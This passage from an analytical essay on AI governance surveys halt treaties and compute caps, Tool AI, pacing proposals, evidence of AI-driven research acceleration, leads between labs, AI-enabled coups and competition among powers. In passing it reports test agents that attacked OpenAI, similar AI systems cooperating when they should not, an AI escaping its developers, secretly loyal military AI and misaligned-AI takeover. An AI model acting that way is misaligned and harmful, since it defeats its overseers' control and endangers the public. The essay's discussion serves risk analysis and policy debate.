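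A halt would also do irreversible harm, because people would die waiting for cures. Suppose a 30-year halt cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 2 percent. That would save about 640 million of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation. But about 60 million people die each year, so some 1.8 billion would die during the halt. If superintelligence would have saved half of them, the halt would cause more deaths among people now alive than it prevented, but if it would have saved only a fifth, the halt would prevent more than it caused. On a total view that includes future people, the halt is much better, because extinction would prevent all of their lives.

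### An off switch, then a halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate the danger of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Middling |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
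| Light regulation | High | High | Middling | Middling |
| Threatened sabotage | Middling | Low | High | Middling |

Under light regulation, companies keep racing much as they do now. Barnett and Scher expect foreign spies to steal the best models, and doubt governments will leave companies alone once AI affects national security. A US national project would have to stay ahead of China, avoid a war, control an intelligence explosion and turn its lead into lasting dominance. A regime based on threats of sabotage resembles the MAIM standoff. It works only while rival states can disrupt AI projects but terrorists can't steal from them.

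The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build it without agreeing to use it, so Barnett and Scher hope that people who doubt the risk of extinction will support it too. A halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped its developers. Governments would deal with the emergency, pause development for months or years, and then set up a moratorium that could last decades or centuries. Barnett and Scher leave mostly open what would follow, and concede that a halt is not a complete strategy.

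The ratings are judgements, and they depend on the view that alignment may take decades to solve. If alignment turned out to be much easier, the other three scenarios would carry far less risk of losing control, and the halt would lose its main advantage. Even on these ratings, a halt does no better on harmful lock-in than light regulation.

### What a halt treaty would contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for such a halt, led by the United States and China. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

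The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those that use more than 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so even a new run of that size would be banned. People could keep using existing models.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they would take about two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to reach the lower one.

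These limits would weaken over time, because the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without approval. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce this ban through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

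Under one proposal, governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. A shorter pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research, but people would first have to trust those systems or be able to control them.

Scher and colleagues also want development to stop before anyone trains AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Once such AI exists, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. That point may be close. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems, though Amodei says AI can't yet build its successor without people.

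### Who would do the watching

A council of the United States and China would govern the treaty and could admit other states. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is worse because the first superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control. They suggest joint control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

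Stopping short of superintelligence is a good option compared with an uncontrolled race. The case for it is weaker against a joint AI project, which would need similar inspections but would also produce the benefits of advanced AI. The two governments would watch each other's AI projects closely, but neither would have much reason to object if the other used the same powers against its own citizens.

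The surveillance might also have to grow. If researchers kept finding more efficient training methods in secret, home computers might eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. So a long halt could help create a permanent surveillance state.

### Halts that come from accidents or war

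Governments might also stop because something has already gone wrong. Two of the eight scenarios by Pavel and colleagues end in a halt, but neither closely resembles the halt MIRI wants.

In The Corked Bottle, an AI incident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors check their data centres. The United States and China sign, but they secretly continue development at a slower pace, because verification is patchy and AGI would be very valuable. Each watches the other for signs of cheating, such as a burst of scientific discoveries or unusual economic growth, and either could openly break the treaty at any time. The scenario assumes that the accident comes early and that AGI remains hard to build, so that only a few actors have to be restrained.

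In the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, China believes the United States is pulling permanently ahead. American chip controls add to its fear of economic strangulation, much as sanctions did for Japan before it attacked Pearl Harbor. China takes drastic action, perhaps by threatening to seize Taiwan, and the conflict could spiral out of control. Pavel and colleagues note that China has nuclear weapons and close trade links, which Japan lacked and which might restrain it. They don't explain how the conflict would halt AI, but a war over Taiwan could destroy the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. The war would interrupt AI development without creating any authority to govern it, so the race could resume afterward.

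### Tool AI

People could limit what kind of AI they build instead of how much computing power goes into it. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes a future with "Tool AI": advanced, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, wanted to explore whether such systems could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from AGI.

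In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the Tool AI scenario, defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A tool lacks at least one of these. A program that predicts protein shapes may do so better than any human, but it can't do anything else. A chatbot can discuss almost any subject, but it may need constant human direction.

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenario after interviewing experts, nearly all of whom preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term. In the scenario, public funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens, so that people who lose their jobs still have an income. The experts' support surprised a commenter, because only one of 39 people in an EA Forum survey had voted to ban AI agents. elteerkers (2025) replied in *Foresight Institute launches two possible future scenarios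 with AI* that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim stage that left AGI possible later. They might have answered differently if asked about making Tool AI permanent.

A cap on autonomy would probably be harder to enforce than a cap on computing power. Inspectors can count chips, but the same model can be a tool or an agent depending on the software around it. A simple program that lets a chatbot run commands and then prompts it for the next step turns it into an agent. Companies would be tempted to do this whenever human approval slowed their work.

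### What a cap would cost

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, compares two modeled economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human workers more productive. In Agent World, computers run AI agents that can copy themselves and do tasks at least as well as people. These agents join the research workforce, so investing in computers adds researchers, whose ideas make the economy grow faster. Because many inputs are uncertain, Sytsma ran the model many times with different values.

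On average, Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points faster per year than Tool World's and was 3.6 times as large by 2045. A steady 3.8-point lead over 20 years would make it only about 2.1 times as large, but a minority of simulations with explosive growth pulled up the average. In some of these, Agent World's economy ended up several orders of magnitude larger. The median lead was 2.6 points, which would make the economy about 1.7 times as large. The results depend most on how much people invest in computing power and how many agents a given amount of it can run. Where agents made up at least 90 percent of researchers, the growth lead reached 25 points or more by 2045.

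Sytsma calculates that giving up Agent World until 2045 would be justified only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or a fairer distribution, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP, depending on people's attitude to risk. Spread over 20 years, that is 6 to 14 percent of today's GDP each year.

The model assumes that developers solve alignment and that the economy adapts without major costs. It therefore leaves out AI takeover and social upheaval, which are the main reasons to consider a cap. Even a fairly small risk could justify one. Suppose people value avoiding their own death at 100 times a year's output per person, which is less than American regulators assume. The cap would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of everyone dying by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. A cut that large is easily possible under Amodei's estimate of the danger but impossible under LeCun's.

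GDP is also a poor measure of welfare, because it doesn't show who receives the output or how the agents fare. If the agents have welfare, Agent World could be much better or much worse than its GDP suggests. A halt would probably cost more than the RAND estimate, because AI keeps improving in Tool World, while MIRI's treaty would stop most progress on general models.

### Slowing down instead

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). OpenAI paused training because of the July attack by its test agents, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world might need to pace AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

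On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* stresses that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. Their request is similar to MIRI's off switch, but they didn't commit themselves to a halt.

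Amodei went further in September. In an essay covered by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On 30 November he outlined a law for American frontier companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main parts:

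- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators with the same access as employees
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

Anthropic already keeps new frontier models out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six generations of models a year, even if AI could build each one instantly. This would give people time to study each model, but it would not limit how capable models eventually become.

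Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a cap would be much higher than MIRI's or Tool AI's.

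Critics call such plans regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that only established companies could afford the lawyers needed to comply, as Freedom Bunker reported. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, written before the November plan, also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies in September to slow down voluntarily if they were worried. He said their campaign was a bid for regulatory capture if they refused to do so without new rules, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges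 voluntary action*.

The charge is more convincing for audits and risk assessments, which would take a larger share of a small company's budget, than for the waiting period. The waiting period would mostly hold back the leaders if, like Anthropic's own rule, it applied only to models that advance the frontier. Sacks's advice also does not address why companies want a common rule. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that slowed down alone could quickly lose its place. Le Pogam's other objection is harder to answer. He says Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to restrain the officials who could shut it down.

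Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. His own plan has a milder version of this problem. He thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and two or three waits of 60 to 90 days could use up six months of that lead if they delayed progress by their full length. The United States would then have to choose between keeping the speed limit and its lead, unless China agreed to a limit too, which Sacks thinks unlikely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, but an American law alone would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

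## Will one project pull far ahead of the rest?

Amodei's waiting periods could shorten American companies' lead over Chinese ones by about six months. How much that matters depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. If a lead of a few months gives little advantage, no project can impose its will on the others, and a single world authority could come about only by agreement. A large advantage may let whichever project is ahead at the right moment choose the regime for everybody.

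Whether one project pulls far ahead depends on the size of its head start, how fast its AI improves, whether improvements get harder to find, how long it takes to turn better AI into power, and what states and rivals do in the meantime.

### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every d months, a project L months ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as one that follows it and improves at the same rate.

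| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 8 | about 8,000 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 64 | 67 million |

A three-month lead gives a project a useful edge at the slowest of the three paces of progress, but at the fastest its rivals would be almost irrelevant. So the pace of progress can matter far more than the length of the lead, though nobody has ever observed either of the two faster paces.

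The 3.6 months is the doubling time of the "time horizon", the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes half the time. It comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November post by METR. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. The tasks are mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check, so time horizons don't measure power, and a state with a 27-hour model would not be 1.8 times as strong as a state with a 15-hour one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models' abilities are so uneven that their horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably span several orders of magnitude.

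### Whether self-improvement speeds up or runs down

Suppose AI systems do the research that improves them, each doubling of capability doubles the speed at which they do research, and the first doubling takes four months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes 75 percent as long (1.5/2). The doublings take 4 months, 3 months, 2.25 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 16 months, though something else, such as chips or electricity, would run out first. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research, it takes 25 percent longer than the last, and progress slows.

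Suppose a rival stays exactly three months behind the leader. After four months, the leader is about 1.7 times as capable as the rival in both cases. After 14 months, it is about 9 times as capable in the first case and about 1.4 times as capable in the second.

Research also needs computing power for experiments, which extra AI labour can't supply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If both normally contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding new methods, tripling the rate of discovery takes 3² = 9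 times as much labour. Because researchers find the easy ideas first, Cotra puts the requirement today at roughly ten times as much, but calls the figure very uncertain.

Large gains on one part of the work therefore produce smaller gains overall. In a recurring internal test at Anthropic, models sped up a piece of training code about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* (2026). Nobody thinks Anthropic's overall progress sped up nearly that much.

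METR tried to measure the returns to research spending directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and that each further gain of 1 percent took roughly $2,500 worth of work. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 a run. The two best gained 1 and 1.5 percent, while $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4 percent. The models were better value than people only on small budgets, at most $3,300. This is evidence that AI models doing research run into diminishing returns sooner than human researchers, but the estimate for humans is rough, and AI companies have released much stronger models since July.

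### The evidence on speed

The most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On the company's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It foresaw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study.

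Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts by saying the details could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR itself points out flaws in the remaining public evidence. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison.

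Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra notes that this fits the tenfold estimate well, but METR gave the polls very little weight. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that makes the agents worth a much smaller speed-up of 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times. Respondents at both companies may not have thought very hard about their answers.

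OpenAI also tracked how often its agents finished real research tasks alone. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these figures gives a time horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is less than a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's test tasks. The horizon on real tasks doubled about every five months, which is still fast but slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80 percent reliability and finds that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

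The acceleration is also concentrated in some kinds of work. The three measures on which Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and so reward the model in training. Kinniment and colleagues at METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research next is probably closer to that task than to debugging. If AI can't choose well, people will remain the bottleneck, and the first of the two cases above won't begin.

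Google DeepMind's evidence seems contradictory. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recent gains to recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). But he meant AI systems that help to develop later models under human oversight, and AI was already helping in October. Google may have changed how it describes its work more than how it does the work.

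### The gaps between developers

So far the speed-up hasn't produced a clear leader. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record, set by an OpenAI model, was 169. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead was worth roughly four months of progress. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

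By the time of the tie, Anthropic had been moving at about 1.9 times its old pace for a year. A rival that had kept to the old pace over that year would have fallen behind by nearly 11 months of ordinary progress. OpenAI did not fall behind, so it has probably sped up by a similar amount. If AI helps every leading company about equally, progress gets faster without any company pulling away, although each month of lead then represents more progress.

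Anyone can download open-weight models, so every project has access to at least their level of capability. In December the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. At METR's doubling time, that gap means the closed models can complete tasks 1.8 times as long.

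The strongest models aren't public, however. Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Axios reported in November that both Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they sell. If the hidden models are three months ahead of the public ones, the true gap to open-weight models is six months and the ratio is 3.2. One company's hidden models may also be well ahead of the other's, even if their public models are tied.

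A lead in chips is harder to copy than a lead in methods. Someone who steals a model still needs the data centres to run it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. A project with the same model as its rival but ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers.

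### From capability to power

Better AI doesn't by itself give anyone power over other people. An AI that finds flaws in software could be used in attacks within hours, but a better drone designed by AI still has to be built in factories. If a new weapon takes a year to build and a rival gets the design three months after the leader does, the leader will have the weapon to itself for three months. Before that, the rest of the world will have had a year to notice what the leader was doing.

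The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It didn't use that lead to rule the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on Eastern Europe in the same period. America had only a handful of bombs at first, and most Americans didn't want another war. To be decisive, a lead in AI would have to be larger than the American lead was, or its holder would have to be more willing to use it.

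Secrecy would help the leader, since rivals can't respond to a project they don't know about. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how states might behave as AI shifts the balance between them, notes that two years passed between a defector's account of the Soviet biological weapons programme and the first foreign inspections. In two years, a project with a doubling time of 3.6 months would improve about a hundredfold. But a project as large as today's leading ones would struggle to hide its data centres, and the essay predicts that other nuclear states would treat a secret attempt as extremely threatening.

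Rivals who do notice could copy the leader, bargain with it or sabotage it, and the leader's own government could take it over. Companies are also becoming more secretive. In a January interview, DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis said that commercial pressure now keeps research private that companies would once have published, and that this and a shortage of memory chips were slowing the field (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Secrecy slows followers most, because the leader already knows what they have yet to find out.

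A leader could also choose to wait for the others, but this is unlikely, since Anthropic said in June that it would pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same.

### Taking power inside one state

A small group could also use AI to take over its own country, which requires a lead over the country's other institutions but not over foreign rivals. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that this could happen even in established democracies. They begin by noting that rulers, including dictators, have always needed the cooperation of many other people, because soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders.

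Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to weaken this check in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. And a few senior people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

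A conspiracy is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If AI systems do the work of all but 20 of them, that chance rises to 82 percent.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same report, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects as the most likely plotters. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin 2025) describes a different route for each. Officers could subvert the existing armed forces. A private group could build AI-controlled forces. Elected leaders could use AI to dismantle checks and balances while formally remaining in office. This last route is the hardest to recognise because no single step need look like a coup.

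Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI use models that nobody else can. Those models are nowhere near enough to overthrow a government by themselves, but it matters how long the companies keep them private. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that comparable capabilities soon reach competitors and eventually open models. This spread makes it harder for one group to keep the capabilities to itself, but it also lets smaller groups attack important digital systems at a delicate political moment. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. Whoever seizes power has to hold it, so the loyalty of the armed forces and the administration is probably the larger worry.

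Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers works only if their systems don't share a hidden flaw, and METR's findings on the July attack suggest that similar systems may cooperate when they shouldn't.

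If one of these coups happened in China or the United States today, a tiny group would control that country, but there would still be several world powers. The coup would produce a world dictator only if the country were far ahead of the others. A wide lead therefore makes domestic safeguards in the leading country more important to people everywhere else.

### Does history tend towards fewer states?

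Bostrom argues that history tends towards a singleton. On one rough account, there were 10,000 tribes ten thousand years ago, and there are about 195 states now. The number has therefore halved between five and six times, or about once every 1,800 years. Going from 195 states to one would take between seven and eight more halvings, or over 13,000 years at the same rate. AI would have to speed up the trend a thousandfold to reach one state in about 13 years.

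The trend toward fewer states has also reversed. The historian Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, but Europe now has more than 40 states. UN membership has nearly quadrupled since 1945, which is an even larger reversal. Communications, weapons and industry all improved enormously in that period, so better technology doesn't always lead to fewer states.

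A more careful version of the claim counts only states that no other state could rule. There were perhaps eight of these great powers in 1900 and two after 1945, which gives the claim some support. But going from two to one would be different, because earlier empires and kingdoms absorbed neighbours that couldn't destroy them in return. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and a country that wanted to absorb one of them would have to disarm it first. History is therefore little guide to whether AI could make that possible.

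### Published odds

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve are much easier to find than forecasts of who will end up in charge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several from the weeks around METR's study of Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very many people or the government will be overthrown. Most people in the field think such extreme risks are a few years away. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

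*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* estimates a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries to win sole power and a one-third chance that it aims for an arrangement among several states. It gives an attempt at sole power a one-quarter chance of avoiding catastrophe, because a race leaves little room for safety work, and a cooperative attempt a three-quarters chance.

| Aim of the leading project | Chance it tries | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance of both |
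|---|---|---|---|
| Sole power | 2/3 | 1/4 | about 17% |
| Several powers | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

The remaining 58 percent or so is existential catastrophe, mostly a takeover by misaligned AI. If humanity avoids catastrophe, the odds are therefore 3 to 2 that there will be several powers rather than one. That order depends on the guessed chances of avoiding catastrophe. If attempts at either outcome avoided catastrophe half the time, the chance of a sole power would be 33 percent and of several powers 17 percent. The essay gives no model behind any of its inputs, so the figures are best read as one person's considered opinion.

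The essay's categories also differ from Bostrom's. Two of its four stories about several powers end with the nuclear states running one joint superintelligence project that follows the wishes of all of them, and a third ends with AI systems enforcing a treaty that no state can break. Bostrom would call at least the first two singletons in which several governments share control. The catastrophes could include cases where a single AI rules alone. So even on the essay's own numbers, the chance that the world ends up with one decision-making agency at the top could be well above 17 percent, while the chance that one country rules the rest would not change.

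## Would competition wear away what makes lives good?

If no project pulls far ahead, several powers will go on competing, perhaps for centuries. A power that spends money on leisure, art or care for the weak has less left for growth and weapons. Given enough time, the powers that spend least on these could end up with nearly everything, even if AI systems always did what their owners wanted.

### Changes that nobody chose

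Competition may have made lives worse when farming spread. On one popular account, farmers got more calories from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew faster and they won the fights that followed. But farming also brought slavery and much more infectious disease, and few hunter-gatherers would have chosen a world of farms. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses this example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*.

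Assadi calls the result of such a process an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand. Those who live in the new world will probably still approve of it, because a society works better when its members like the way things are.

People in most countries now live far above subsistence, so competition hasn't kept everyone poor. Assadi argues that this is only because economies are growing faster than populations, which may not last. The laws of nature probably limit how well any task can be done, so technical progress should eventually slow down, while digital minds would be very easy to copy. Suppose average income is 20 times what is needed to survive. If the population grows one percentage point a year faster than the economy, that surplus disappears in about 300 years. If a population of digital minds doubled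 every month while the economy stood still, the surplus would be gone in a little over four months.

The economist Robin Hanson calls the present period a "dreamtime", when people can afford beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. Assadi is less sure that human birth rates alone would end this period, because researchers dispute whether the most fertile groups must eventually take over.

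### Ways for good values to lose

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the worry that competition would wear away what makes lives good in "Can Goodness Compete?", a talk he gave in July 2025 at a workshop on life after AGI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises the workshop. Carlsmith thinks people often confuse several different problems.

One is that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI, which he thinks is true of almost all work in the long run. But human values could still do well. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. AI systems could similarly earn money and provide protection for people who can't do either themselves.

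This requires AI that pursues what people value, which may be harder to build than AI that pursues something simpler. Researchers call this kind of disadvantage an alignment tax. Clicks are easier to measure than whether a life is going well, so a company that trains its AI to get clicks may advance faster than one that trains its AI to improve lives. Carlsmith sets this problem aside to ask what would be left if technical research eliminated the tax.

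Rivals would still get into conflicts that leave all of them worse off, such as the arms races and wasteful races into space that Bostrom wants a singleton to prevent. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic, because nobody wants these outcomes and better technology should help people make agreements that last. Models of races between AI developers suggest that such agreements are difficult when neither side can check on the other, though both sides would want one.

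Carlsmith thinks the remaining problem is the hardest. Some values may themselves be a handicap, because people who hold them spend resources on things other than growth or refuse to do what winning requires.

### Copying the best strategy

The usual reason to doubt that good values are a handicap is the assumption Paul Christiano set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a mathematical argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any move and then use the second player's strategy.

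The assumption, applied to the future, is that any group can copy whatever strategy gains the most influence, then use that influence for its own ends. Suppose one AI's only goal is to make paper clips and another's goal is to create happy minds. Both need energy, factories and defences first, so they would behave identically until they turned to those goals, and neither would have an advantage. People who started with 99 percent of the world's resources could then expect to keep about that share.

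Good values might prevent people from copying a rival in several ways:

- They may rule out lying, stealing or breaking promises, which a rival is free to do.
- People have fragile bodies to protect, while a rival made only of software may have nothing comparable to lose.
- The most effective strategy might involve tyranny or suffering, so copying it would destroy what the influence was for.
- Cautious people stop to check whether a plan is wrong, and a rival that never asks can act sooner.
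- An AI that respects its owner's decisions also has to respect the owner's mistakes, and a rival with no owner doesn't.

Liberal countries have done well over the past hundred years or so, but Carlsmith thinks this is too short a period, with too few kinds of government, to show which political system is the most competitive. He also accepts that the assumption only has to hold against rivals that come into existence, not every imaginable one.

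His worst case is an agent that values growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. He calls such agents "locusts", though he came to regret the word. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. The paper-clip maker would rather turn the galaxy into paper clips, so it could agree with the maker of happy minds that neither will burn any galaxies. No such deal is possible with a locust, because it values the burning itself.

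A world of locusts might have some value. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if every mind that can model itself is conscious, there would be a great many conscious beings. Carlsmith is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure, and suggests that such a world might be like wild nature, with both good and bad in it. It might also contain a lot of suffering.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require much control over competition, at least to keep locusts from becoming powerful. That could mean forbidding people to create them, or limiting reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. A singleton could enforce such rules, but he finds that idea frightening too. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

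### One point of growth

A small difference in growth is enough to shift nearly all resources from one group to another. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One grows 10 percent a year, and the other spends some of its income on welfare and grows 9 percent. After t years the first group's share is

1.10ᵗ / (1.10ᵗ + 1.09ᵗ)

which is about 71 percent after 100 years and 99 percent after 500.

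The result depends heavily on the assumption that welfare costs a fixed proportion of the group's wealth. If instead each group starts with 100 units and the second spends 1 unit on welfare every year, however rich it becomes, it still grows by 9 percent in the first year, but the cost soon becomes trivial relative to its wealth.

| Years | First group's share if welfare always takes one point off growth | First group's share if welfare costs a fixed sum |
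|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
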